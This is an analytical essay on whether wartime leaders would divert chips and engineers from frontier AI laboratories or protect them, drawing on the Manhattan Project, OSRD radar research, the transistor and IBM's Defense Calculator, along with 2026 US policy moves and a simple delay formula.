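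The financial cost would be bearable. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each peaked at about 0.4% of American output, or roughly $100 billion a year today, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. At the price Anthropic pays SpaceXAI, $100 billion would rent about 2.2 million chips for a year, more than any laboratory used at the end of 2025.

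How many chips the armed forces would give up by exempting the laboratories depends on the war. In the smaller of the earlier estimates for a war with a great power, the armed forces would need less than 2% of a fleet like OpenAI's. Commanders would then give up very little by exempting the laboratories, but diversion would barely have slowed the laboratories anyway. If the cyber agents ran on a model that took 50 times as much computing power to run, they would need nearly half of such a fleet, and a cyber command would want every chip left with researchers. Leaders' beliefs about whether frontier AI is a decisive weapon would matter most in that kind of war, when acting on them would also take the most chips from the armed forces. A war that cut off Taiwan's factories would make the sacrifice greater, because the armed forces could no longer buy replacement chips.

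An enemy might also attack the protected programme. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) accept much of Aschenbrenner's premise about power but draw nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that a country that saw a rival approaching AI dominance would sabotage the attempt, first with cyberattacks and if necessary with strikes on data centres. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In a Lawfare interview, Hendrycks said that Americans could not count on a substantial lead to exploit. Fear of starting a war restrains a would-be saboteur in peacetime, but much of that restraint is gone once the two countries are fighting.

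Theft could also destroy a lead. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which supports government involvement, claims that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every frontier laboratory. Nobody can check that claim from public evidence, but if it is true, China could copy a protected model within weeks of the United States finishing it.

### How the American bomb got its priority

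The American government was slow to take the atomic bomb seriously. Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about it in 1939, but Situational Awareness recounts that the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for a grant of $6,000. In 1941, American officials ignored for months a British report that a bomb was feasible. Leo Szilard, who had drafted Einstein's letter, thought that official sluggishness had delayed the project by at least a year. The full-scale effort began only in December 1941, more than two years after the warning.

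In March 1942 Vannevar Bush, the head of wartime research, told Roosevelt that a bomb might be ready in 1944. Roosevelt replied that time was "very much of the essence". His support did not immediately get the project materials. By that summer, officials ranked urgent military orders from AA-1 down to AA-4 and kept a special AAA rating for emergencies. In July General Lucius Clay, who oversaw the Army's material requirements, gave the project AA-3, because AA-1 and AA-2 were for weapons and equipment that the forces already needed. He offered AAA for individual items on request. One of the project's officers noticed that an ordinary explosives plant he had been building in Pennsylvania had the same AA-3 rating.

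Clay acted as the diversion argument predicts. Faced with a shortage, he ranked a secret project that might produce something in two years below weapons that would reach troops within months.

Bush was unhappy with the slow progress, and in September the Army put Colonel Leslie Groves in charge. Two days after learning of his new job, Groves asked Donald Nelson, the chairman of the WPB, for authority to issue AAA ratings himself. Groves says in his memoirs that Nelson refused at first, but signed after Groves threatened to tell Roosevelt that the project should be abandoned because the WPB would not cooperate.

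The AAA priority rating was too disruptive for the Manhattan Project to use routinely, because each AAA order delayed someone else's, and Groves had promised to use it sparingly. Most of the project's purchases had lower ratings, and the project did not get general AA-1 authority until 1 July 1944, about a year before the first test.

The Manhattan Project competed for parts mainly with other urgent programmes, not civilian industry. Early in 1942 Japan had captured the plantations that supplied about 90% of American rubber, and the government was hurrying to build synthetic rubber plants. Refineries also had to make far more 100-octane aircraft fuel. Both programmes, and the builders of escort ships, needed the same kinds of valves, pumps, heat exchangers and instruments as the uranium plants. Their managers could fairly claim that the war depended on them, since an army without tyres could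 not move. Groves and the other officials fought over parts case by case.

The project avoided these fights where it could by using materials that nobody else wanted. Copper was scarce, so the Treasury lent about 14,700 tons of silver from its vaults to make the windings for the magnets at Oak Ridge. Uranium had few other uses. The project cost under 1% of what the United States spent on the war.

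The bomb still came too late to use against Germany, which surrendered two months before the first test in July 1945. In November 1944, American investigators in Strasbourg had found papers showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the work continued, and in August 1945 the United States used two bombs against Japan. Fear of a German bomb had started the project, but by 1944 it had enough money, staff and sponsors to continue without that fear.

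### Why Germany did not build one

Germany made the opposite choice with much the same knowledge of physics. In early 1942 the army's weapons office, which had been funding uranium research, decided that the work would not produce a weapon in time to affect the war and handed most of it to civilian science administrators.

On 4 June 1942 the physicist Werner Heisenberg and several colleagues met Albert Speer, the armaments minister, in Berlin. According to Speer's memoirs, Heisenberg said a bomb was possible in principle but would take years. Speer offered money and materials, and the physicists asked for so little that he suggested they take one or two million marks. That autumn he asked again when a bomb could be ready, and they told him to expect nothing for three or four years. He thought the war would be over long before then, so he dropped the idea of a bomb. Research on a reactor continued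 on a small scale. Speer published this account 24 years after the war and may have flattered his own judgement, but it is consistent with the small sums Germany spent.

The payoff formula makes the decision easy to defend. If Speer expected another year of fighting, a project needing three or four years would keep only 2 to 5% of its value. A planner who expected three more years, roughly how long the war in Europe lasted, would have put it at 26 to 37%. German industry was also struggling to replace its losses in Russia, and Allied bombers could have reached any large plant.

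Germany did protect another long project, the V-2 rocket. Hitler had doubted it but gave it top priority in July 1943. The army began firing it at cities only in September 1944, and it came too late and was too inaccurate to change the course of the war. It killed several thousand people, probably fewer than died as forced labourers making it. Leaders can therefore protect a programme because they wrongly believe the weapon will be decisive.

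### What a protected programme needs

These cases suggest that wartime leaders protect a long project when someone they trust gives a credible completion date, when they fear a rival will finish first, when a sponsor is powerful enough to overrule the people who allocate materials, and when the project can mostly use resources that nobody else urgently needs. These conditions are a reasonable guess based on only two atomic programmes and one rocket programme.

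| Condition | United States, 1942 | Germany, 1942 | American frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credible date | 1944, from Bush | Three or four years away, from the physicists | No agreed date |
| Fear of a rival | Strong, though mistaken | Weak | Strong in speeches, uneven in policy |
| Powerful sponsor | Roosevelt, with Bush and Groves | None for a bomb | The president, without a defined programme |
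| Separable resources | Mostly, but not valves and pumps | Few to spare | Chips, which the military can also use |

Frontier AI's biggest disadvantage in winning protection is that its resources have other military uses. Most of the output and equipment of the Manhattan Project's uranium plants would have been no use to an infantry commander, so stopping the project would have freed money, labour and some parts, but no weapons. A training cluster, by contrast, can run intelligence and cyber models after a change of software. The weak security of commercial clusters gives them some accidental protection, because commanders have less reason to want a site where they cannot use secret data. That protection would fade as the government helped laboratories to secure their sites.

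Frontier AI has another advantage over the atomic bomb in winning leaders' protection, because laboratories release a new model every few months and each one can help the fighting, while a half-finished bomb was useless. A sponsor who could not persuade a general to wait for superintelligence might persuade him to wait ten weeks for a better hacking model, and then to wait again for the next one.

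### Electricity as the better comparison

Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, think that comparing AI with nuclear weapons is wrong. They class AI with electricity and the computer as a general-purpose technology, one that keeps improving, has uses almost everywhere, and brings its full benefits only after people have changed the equipment and organisations around it. They argue that these technologies change military power slowly, through many small improvements and the extra output of civilian factories.

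Ding and Dafoe's evidence is the electrification of warfare. Engineers had practical dynamos in the 1870s, but American manufacturing saw the main gains in the 1920s, after factories had been redesigned to give each machine its own motor. Armed forces adapted no faster. The Royal Navy fitted ships with wireless in 1900 but still had only a patchy global network by 1914. The US Navy took about 15 years to absorb radio, partly because captains disliked taking orders from people on land. Ding and Dafoe suggest that if AI follows the same pace from the deep-learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s, it might not have its full military effect until around the 2050s.

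When electricity was new, people expected it to produce a war-winning weapon. Newspapers and magazines promised destructive rays, and the inventor of the Gatling gun imagined a machine that could kill whole armies at the flip of a switch and so bring peace. But the military used electricity mainly for communication, searchlights and aiming guns. Even Bradley Fiske, a naval officer who championed electricity, wrote in 1904 that radio had no military usefulness. Predictions today about AI in war could be just as wrong, by expecting too much or too little.

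Ding and Dafoe also argue that armies gain most from such a technology when their country has a large civilian industry in it. Russia's army did badly at Tannenberg in 1914 partly because it lacked signalling equipment and people trained to encrypt messages, so the Germans knew its marching orders. Russia's submarines were much closer to Britain's standard, since a submarine fleet needs only a small group of specialists. They conclude that a wide supply of ordinary AI engineers matters more than star researchers or the most advanced models.

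A government that accepted this would have little reason to exempt the leading laboratories, and some reason to send their engineers to military units. It might also restrict civilian use of AI, as the US War Industries Board restricted civilian use of electricity in key industrial centres during the First World War so that arms factories had enough.

Electricity is a single case, as Ding and Dafoe acknowledge, and they allow that new technologies may now spread faster. Maven's user numbers doubled during 2026, although having an account is much less than reorganising an army. Radar, which their history also covers, is an exception that matters for the decisive-weapon argument. It rested on a discovery of 1888, but Britain demonstrated it in 1935 and had a working chain of stations ready for the air battles of 1940. The wartime American research office then spent $128 million of its $457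 million budget on radar and countermeasures, more than on anything else. So a general-purpose technology can produce one important application within five years while the rest take decades.

Finding flaws in software is the most likely AI equivalent of radar. If that analogy is right, leaders would have a much stronger case for protecting work on hacking models than for protecting frontier scaling in general, but the same training run may well advance both.

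### Whether leaders hold these beliefs

Aschenbrenner's prediction requires officials to be convinced that frontier AI is a decisive weapon. Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior figures in national security and found no consensus, and nobody who was confident of predicting the future of AI. One said, "We don't have an information gap, we have a visceral belief gap." Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's early AI work, described decision-makers as torn between claims that AI will end the human race and claims that it cannot add four-digit numbers. Richard Danzig, a former Navy secretary, thought that AI's effect on the armed forces depended mainly on how well they absorbed it, a view closer to Ding and Dafoe's than to Aschenbrenner's.

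OpenAI, which published the paper in February 2026, sells models to the Pentagon and so has an interest in how officials see AI. Even so, Pruet and colleagues list decisive advantage among the open uncertainties. They write that either AI is not yet capable enough to change the foundations of national power or nobody has found out how to use it that way.

A war might also start before officials have decided whether AI is a decisive weapon. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* points out that most AI forecasts assume a war with China would be about AI, although China has many other reasons to attack Taiwan and wants its forces ready by 2027. The post suggests that American leaders who did not see AI as decisive might agree to a settlement over Taiwan that loosened limits on chip exports or gave China access to advanced chipmaking technology, and might think they had given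 up little.

Leaders could change their minds during the fighting, as Aschenbrenner's Covid comparison suggests. But the evidence for a decisive AI lead would probably be a classified demonstration that experts disputed, whereas Covid deaths rose publicly every day. More than two years passed between Einstein's letter and a full-scale effort to build the atomic bomb, and Groves did not get authority to use the AAA priority rating until nine months after that. In a war that lasted a year, a change of mind that slow would come too late to keep the laboratories' chips from being diverted.

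### What governments said and did in 2026

The Trump administration adopted a term from the decisive-weapon argument on 29 September 2026, when President Trump ordered official terminology changed from "Artificial Intelligence" to "Super Intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The order applies to federal agencies' official communications where the law allows, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*. Hendrycks and colleagues use the word for AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Under the order, the term also covers a program that sorts satellite pictures, so the change is weak evidence of whether officials expect a weapon like the atomic bomb.

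Trump's statements about AI are mixed. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, he called it "bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and the Internet" and said that America must continue to lead the world in it. Both comparisons are with general-purpose technologies that changed economies over decades. He has also repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax". A leader can dismiss the dangers and still believe in the military advantage, but belief in either usually rests on the same forecast of extremely capable machines.

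On the day of the renaming order, executives from Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to outside reviews, risk assessments and internal checks, with cyberattacks among the main concerns. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding". Signing was voluntary, though, and the accord seems to have no legal force. It covers how the companies' models behave and does not guarantee the companies chips, power or staff in a war.

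The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, looks more like a sponsor. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it and reports directly to Trump and his chief of staff. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. Groves got his way in 1942 because he could threaten to go to the president, and Clayton already reports to the president. But the announcement did not state what authority the Force has or give a timetable. Clayton has talked about reviewing existing law and about how financial regulators worked out risk models with banks, which sounds more like regulation than a crash weapons programme.

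The government's actions are better evidence of its beliefs than its speeches, but the actions are mixed. It defended SpaceXAI's gas turbines partly to protect the training of future Grok models, and Trump has told officials to begin giving some AI sites the legal standing of defence facilities. Yet the Pentagon shut out Anthropic over contract terms, and Emil Michael, who still calls the company a risk, helps to lead the Force. If the government thought a few months' lead would decide the next war, it would probably have tried harder to keep Anthropic.

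Export policy is also hard to reconcile with that belief. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a blog post by Dubach that checks the essay's forecasts, finds that its predictions about computing and energy have held up better than those about politics, and that looser chip export controls run against the security response Aschenbrenner expected. Selling advanced chips to China makes sense if AI is a large industry in which American companies should win customers, but much less sense if the chips could help build a weapon that decides a war.

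China's government has shown fewer signs of believing that a single AI system could be decisive. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims to spread existing AI through industry and public services, and targets more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices in key areas by 2027. That strategy fits Ding and Dafoe's argument. Outsiders know far less about what the Chinese armed forces and security services are paying for.

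Axios reported in September that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that month to a channel for AI incidents and to further talks, which Washington calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The talks set no limit on either country's training runs, and Aschenbrenner doubts that any such limit would last, because each side could gain too much by secretly breaking it. A war between the two countries would almost certainly end the talks and strengthen the fear of a rival, which has so far affected American policy unevenly. The American government would then have a sponsor close to the president, but Clayton would still need someone to tell him roughly when the weapon would be ready, as Bush told Roosevelt.

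## Whether wartime research speeds or slows technical progress

A government could take chips and engineers from an AI laboratory without slowing the field if the military work produced knowledge the field needed anyway. The Second World War offers some support for this. American physicists left their own research to work on weapons, yet radar, antibiotics and electronics advanced much faster than in peacetime. Economists still disagree about whether the war helped American technology overall.

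### The Office of Scientific Research and Development

In June 1940 Vannevar Bush and other prominent scientists persuaded President Roosevelt to create a committee that would pay civilian researchers to work on weapons. In 1941 it became part of the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which Bush directed and which also funded medical research. In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) used the agency's records to count 2,254 contracts with 461 contractors, worth more than $9 billion in 2022 prices. At the height of the war, the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight American patents, more than five times the prewar share.

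The First World War had drawn scientists out of their laboratories. OSRD mostly paid universities and companies to do the research, so many scientists could stay where they were. Others had to move because some problems, such as radar, were hard to divide, so the agency concentrated work on them in a few new central laboratories.

OSRD chose projects by asking the armed forces what they needed and judging whether science could supply it in time to help win the war. It put the atomic bomb ahead of advanced rockets, which officials saw as weapons for later wars. It also considered whether a project was technically feasible, because good researchers were scarcer than money, and gave little weight to civilian uses after the war. It picked contractors who could deliver good work quickly. These were often academic physicists, because few engineers had experience with the new problems.

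Radar took the largest share of OSRD's budget. The main centre was the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which opened in late 1940 to exploit the cavity magnetron, a British tube that produced strong radio waves about 10 cm long, a wavelength Germany neglected. The laboratory grew to nearly 4,000 people, and historians usually credit it with designing about half of the Allies' radar. Gross and Sampat found that radar accounted for 6.6% of OSRD's patents, compared with 0.2% of American patents from 1933 to 1940. MIT claimed in 1946 that five years of work had "advanced knowledge in its field by 25 years", but this was its assessment of its own laboratory.

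Penicillin went almost unused for more than a decade after Alexander Fleming noticed its effect in 1928. In 1941 two Oxford scientists brought their mould to the United States. Government researchers in Illinois found that the mould produced far more penicillin when they fed it a by-product of corn starch production, and companies learned to grow it in deep tanks. The US Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) organised the clinical trials and helped to coordinate the companies. American output rose more than 300-fold, from about 21 billion units in 1943 to nearly 7 trillion in 1945. OSRD also spent heavily on trying to make penicillin from chemicals instead of mould. That project failed, and no one succeeded until a chemist at MIT did in 1957.

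Before the war, nobody spent much on either technology. By contrast, investors already fund frontier AI research on a far larger scale. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.95 billion, about as much as OSRD spent during the entire war in 2022 prices. Military money could hardly transform frontier AI as it transformed radar, and taking resources away from frontier AI would slow progress more.

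### What happened to the fields and places that OSRD funded

Gross and Sampat also tested whether OSRD's work had lasting effects. They divided American patents into clusters, each covering one technology in one county, such as communications in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where the Radiation Laboratory stood. For each cluster with at least one OSRD patent, they calculated the share of its 1941–48 patents that OSRD had funded. They then fitted an equation to each year's patents from 1930 to 1970:

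ln P = a + b + β × ln S

Here P is the number of patents filed in the cluster that year, S is the OSRD share, a is a constant for the cluster, and b is a constant for the year. The constant a removes lasting differences between clusters, and b removes changes that affected the whole country. The coefficient β, estimated separately for each year, measures how far clusters with a larger OSRD share had pulled ahead of the others.

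Before 1940 the clusters grew in parallel. Patenting in the heavily funded clusters jumped during the war, fell back when it ended, and then rose for two decades. In Middlesex County, communications patents rose nearly thirtyfold during the war and then returned to their prewar level, but by 1965 they were more than ten times that level.

Gross and Sampat conclude that doubling the OSRD share was associated with 20% more patents by 1960 and 30% more by 1970. They seem to read the coefficients directly as percentages, as in the notes to their tables. If the coefficients are 0.2 and 0.3, an exact doubling gives increases of about 15% and 23%, which are still large. By 1970 the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40 to 50% more patents a year than clusters with no OSRD patents.

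The estimates could be somewhat too high if OSRD chose fields and places that were about to grow anyway. The parallel trends before 1940 and the agency's focus on urgent military needs make this less likely. But most of the effect came from electrical and electronic technology, which might have grown quickly after 1945 without a war.

Little of the later growth came from inventions that cited OSRD's patents or from the agency's contractors. The growth also did not depend on continued government money, since clusters with high and low postwar government funding grew by similar amounts. Gross and Sampat think the war created concentrations of skilled people and companies that attracted more of both. In the late 1960s, the clusters OSRD had funded heavily had more patents from established local firms, firms moving in and new firms. The effect was limited to counties that had been in the top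 5% for patenting in the 1930s, and it was about twice as large in clusters with a leading university.

Employment followed a similar pattern. Counties with OSRD patents in an electrical industry had roughly 90% more jobs in that industry in 1980 than counties without them. This is weaker evidence, because Gross and Sampat had no prewar employment figures for comparison.

Some of the growth in the winning clusters may have come at the expense of others, since patenting fell after the war in clusters with only a little OSRD funding. To see whether the country as a whole gained, Gross and Sampat compared the United States with Britain and France. In the technologies that OSRD had funded most heavily, patenting rose over 50% more in the United States than in the other two countries. This is good evidence that the war shifted American invention towards electronics and communications, but it doesn't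 establish that total invention rose, because the same engineers might otherwise have invented something else.

### Why factories became less productive

The economic historian Alexander Field found that American factories used their resources less efficiently after the Second World War than before it. In *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (2023), he measures total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. It rises when companies find better ways of working and falls when workers or machines stand idle. In manufacturing, it fell by 1.4% a year between 1941 and 1948. The fall was faster during the war, at 3.7% a year from 1941 to 1944 and 5.1% a year from 1941 to 1945.

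At these rates, productivity in 1944 was about 11% below its 1941 level. It fell roughly another 9% in 1945, when the government cancelled contracts and factories began converting back to civilian goods. By 1948 it had partly recovered but was still about 9% lower than in 1941.

Field attributes manufacturing's weak wartime productivity to companies having to make unfamiliar products, and to shortages and hoarding of materials, parts and labour that repeatedly left factories idle, according to a book review reposted by the history site Bunk. Workers became better at making bombers, but far fewer bombers were needed after 1945. The wider economy did little better. Field (2008) found in *The Impact of the Second World War on U.S. Productivity Growth* that productivity outside farming grew more slowly from 1941 to 1948 than before or after. He dates much of the progress behind the postwar boom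 to the 1930s, which *The Great Depression’s Hidden Economic Miracle* (Field, 2026) calls the most technologically progressive decade of the century.

Wartime productivity is hard to measure because the mix of products changed so much. Field therefore relies mainly on comparing 1941 with 1948, which he treats as peacetime years. Robert Gordon remains sceptical of Field's conclusion, according to *The Economic Consequences of US Mobilization for the Second World War*, Field's reply to a symposium on his work.

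AI chips would lose little in being converted to military use, but they could easily sit idle, which would help neither the war effort nor AI research. Many would be underused while they waited for accreditation, and military agencies that feared a shortage might reserve more than they needed.

### Defence research and private research

Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen used data on French companies and on industries across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, to test whether government research money replaces private research or adds to it. Governments may fund industries that are already growing, so a simple comparison could mislead. They therefore predicted each industry's defence research from national defence spending, which changes mostly for military and political reasons, such as the attacks of September 2001.

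*The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, a working paper by Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), estimated that a 10% increase in government-financed research raises private research by 5 to 6%. The paper's estimate for defence research alone was lower, at 4.3%, according to ITIF (2019), a technology-policy think tank in Washington. The paper also found that the extra private research raised productivity, and that companies in the same industry in other countries increased their research too. A military AI programme might therefore help foreign laboratories as well as American ones.

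For example, suppose an industry spends $100 million on research, with the government paying a quarter and companies paying the rest. A 10% rise in government funding adds $2.5 million. If companies respond by raising their own spending by 5 to 6%, they add $3.75 million to $4.5 million.

These estimates apply to ordinary years, when an industry with more money can hire more people and buy more equipment. If a war cut off Taiwan's chip factories, a military contract would bring a laboratory more money but few new chips, so it would probably add little to frontier research.

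Field, Moretti and colleagues, and Gross and Sampat can all be right. OSRD's budget was less than a quarter of what the atomic bomb cost, and the bomb took under 1% of American war spending, so even excellent work at the Radiation Laboratory would hardly have shown in the figures for all manufacturing. Most of the growth in electronics also came after 1950, when Field's main comparison had already ended. Gross and Sampat measure differences between fields and places, while Field measures the efficiency of the whole economy. Wartime research funding can therefore permanently advance the few technologies it supports, even if the war wastes resources on a large scale.

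A frontier AI laboratory would probably see the losses well before any gains. Middlesex County's patents returned to their prewar level soon after 1945, and its rapid growth began in the 1950s. A gain that took five or ten years to appear would come too late to make up for a delay during the war.

### Radar detectors and the transistor

Gains sometimes come sooner. A transistor is a small device, made from a semiconductor such as silicon or germanium, that can amplify or switch an electric current. William Shockley, a physicist at Bell Laboratories, wrote in December 1939 that a semiconductor amplifier should be possible. He and his colleague Walter Brattain tried to build one from copper oxide in early 1940 and failed. Both then turned to war work, much of it on finding submarines.

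Their own research stopped, but the armed forces needed better semiconductors for radar. The vacuum tubes of the time handled the faint echoes of 10 cm radar badly, so engineers used a detector made of a fine wire touching a silicon crystal. The early detectors were unreliable because impurities varied from one crystal to the next. Researchers at Bell Laboratories, several universities and the chemical company Du Pont learned to purify silicon and germanium and to add small, controlled amounts of other elements. Gross and Sampat list semiconductors among the fields in which OSRD funded a large share of the decade's patents.

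Bell Laboratories formed a semiconductor group in 1945 under Shockley and the chemist Stanley Morgan. The group included Brattain and John Bardeen, a physicist who had spent the war at a Navy laboratory. In December 1947 Bardeen and Brattain made a working transistor from a piece of the improved germanium.

The war took the inventors away from the project for roughly four years, but it also gave them a much better material. Nobody can know whether Shockley and Brattain would have succeeded sooner if they had stayed, but their failure in 1940 suggests that they would have struggled with the materials of the day. A second invention supports the view that radar research helped. Herbert Mataré had worked on radar detectors for the German company Telefunken during the war. In 1948 he and Heinrich Welker built a very similar amplifier in Paris, apparently before they knew about the one from Bell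 Laboratories.

Radar work helped the development of the transistor because radar engineers had to solve the problem that was also holding back semiconductor research. Military work on a related but different problem, such as a better aiming system for guns, would have occupied the same physicists and helped much less.

### IBM's Defense Calculator

A war pushed IBM, a cautious company, into a new technology. In 1950 it dominated the market for punched-card office machines but had no electronic computer for sale. Its chairman, Thomas Watson Sr., had blocked a design that stored data on magnetic tape because he was committed to cards.

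When the Korean War began in June 1950, IBM offered its help to the government. Two of its managers, James Birkenstock and Cuthbert Hurd, studied what military customers needed and proposed a general-purpose scientific computer. IBM might make 30 of them. Jones (1994), a history of the machine and its successors, dates the meeting on the proposal to January 1951. The name, the Defense Calculator, helped win over Watson, according to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on May 21st*.

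IBM used its own money for the design so that it would own any patents, according to History of Computer Communications' *The Entrance of IBM*, which draws largely on the memoirs of Watson's son. The war prompted the project and provided most of its customers, but IBM kept the results. Many of the engineers in IBM's electronics group also had useful experience from working on radar in an earlier war, according to *Military Roots*.

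IBM finished the prototype by April 1952, but the machine came too late to matter much in the Korean War. The first customer received one in the spring of 1953, and when the fighting stopped that July, customers had at most six of the 19 machines.

According to Jones, IBM went ahead with a computer for businesses while it built the Defense Calculator. This machine, the Tape Processing Machine, was later sold as the IBM 702, but it ran well behind the military project. Snyder, Lathroum and Hogan, analysts from the Armed Forces Security Agency, the codebreaking organisation that became the NSA, inspected it in December 1951. They wrote in *Trip Report* (1951) that its central computer was nearly complete but that the magnetic drum and most of the input and output equipment were not. When they pressed the engineers for a production date, one guessed that it was about two years away.

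They advised against renting the machine, which was slower than the agency's own computers, and warned that asking IBM to hurry might lead to uneconomical changes in its production schedule. IBM announced the 702 in September 1953, for delivery in 1955. The Defense Calculator may have taken engineers from the commercial machine, but the trip report does not explain why that machine was behind schedule. The machine was also a poor fit for the one military customer that examined it.

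Technical knowledge moved in both directions between the projects. Work on the Tape Processing Machine encouraged IBM to give the Defense Calculator magnetic tape, in a format that became an industry standard for about 15 years. IBM also learned how strong demand was when it raised the monthly rent from about $8,000 to $17,600 and customers still honoured their contracts. It later sold 123 of a faster successor, the IBM 704, which was the first computer to run Fortran, the programming language that scientists used for decades.

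The US Army paid for ENIAC, which also led to civilian and scientific computers, so IBM's experience was not unusual in early computing. But IBM's experience is a poor guide to AI laboratories, because the Korean War helped the company mainly by overcoming its chairman's reluctance to build computers. Anthropic and OpenAI have no such reluctance and already spend everything they can raise on better models.

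### What military AI work would return to frontier models

No published study seems to measure how much military AI work helps frontier models, so the sorting below is an inference from how each kind of work is done. It depends on whether the results would improve models in general, whether secrecy rules would let a laboratory use them, and whether the laboratory would have produced them just as soon without the military.

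| Military work | Likely return | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Making models cheaper to run | High | The same software produces training attempts |
| Making agents reliable on long tasks | Fairly high | Commercial agents fail in similar ways |
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | Fairly high | A computer can check success, and the skill overlaps with programming |
| Running finished models for planning and intelligence | Low | It uses chip time, and the records stay secret |
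| Training models further on classified data | Low | The data and the resulting models cannot leave secure networks |
| Connecting models to military databases and equipment | Very low | The work suits only one customer |

More efficient inference would speed frontier development the most, because reinforcement learning consists largely of inference. If generating attempts takes 70% of each training step, a figure within the range that Gholipour and colleagues collected, and military engineers cut the chip time needed to serve models by a quarter, each step would take about 17% less time. Laboratories already have strong commercial reasons to make inference more efficient, so a military programme would probably bring such improvements forward by months at most.

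Military work on reliable agents could also carry over to civilian use. A planning agent that has to work for hours, notice its own mistakes and recover from a lost network connection needs much the same abilities as one that manages a company's accounts. A laboratory could reuse the training methods even if it could not keep the military records. Armed forces might also demand more reliability than ordinary customers do, which would push laboratories to solve problems they had postponed.

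Cyber work has a further advantage because a laboratory can use the outcome of each attack for reinforcement learning, and much of the work needs no secret data. A model that gets better at breaking into servers will probably get better at programming, but it may gain little in biology or law. A government might also forbid the laboratory from including the hacking skill in models it sells to the public.

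Training an image model to recognise a new missile launcher in radar pictures teaches engineers little about building a larger language model, and the laboratory could not keep the model or the pictures. Integration work teaches them even less, because linking Maven to another database or writing security approval documents solves problems that only the Pentagon has. Some experience with isolated networks might help a laboratory protect its models from theft, but it would not make the models more capable.

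The effect of these returns on the length of a delay can be estimated by adding one term to the earlier formula. Let r be the research value of an hour of military chip time, compared with an hour of the laboratory's own research:

T = −ln(1 − d × (1 − r)) / ln G

As before, d is the share of research compute withheld and G is the yearly growth in research compute. If r is zero, the formula does not change. If r is 1, diversion causes no delay, and if r is higher, the field ends up ahead, as may have happened with microwave radar during the war. In the earlier estimate, 100,000 cyber agents running on an expensive model took up 45% of a large laboratory's fleet and caused a delay of about five months. That delay would shrink to about three months if a third of the agents' chip time produced useful training examples, and to a little over two months if half of it did.

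Those are generous values for r, because a cyber command uses most of its chip time to search for flaws rather than train a model. Failed attempts may still be useful for training, but only if the laboratory can see them. For staff work and intelligence, r is probably close to zero, since an officer's questions to a finished model do not improve it. Outside cyber operations, the military would use most of its chips to run finished models. Work with higher returns, such as improving serving software, needs skilled engineers more than large numbers of chips.

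Diverting engineers to military work may therefore benefit later research more than diverting chips does, particularly if the engineers spent the war making agents work on unreliable networks. Engineers sent to integrate old databases would learn much less that was useful to the laboratory, which would have lost a year of their research.

Secrecy would delay civilian use of wartime advances. After the war, MIT published the Radiation Laboratory's methods in 28 volumes, which companies and universities used for years. Radar changed slowly enough that methods published two or three years after the work were still valuable. Frontier laboratories release new models every few months, so a training method classified for three years would probably be out of date by its release. Officials could reduce the loss by classifying only the targets, data and finished military models, and letting laboratories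 use the general methods immediately.
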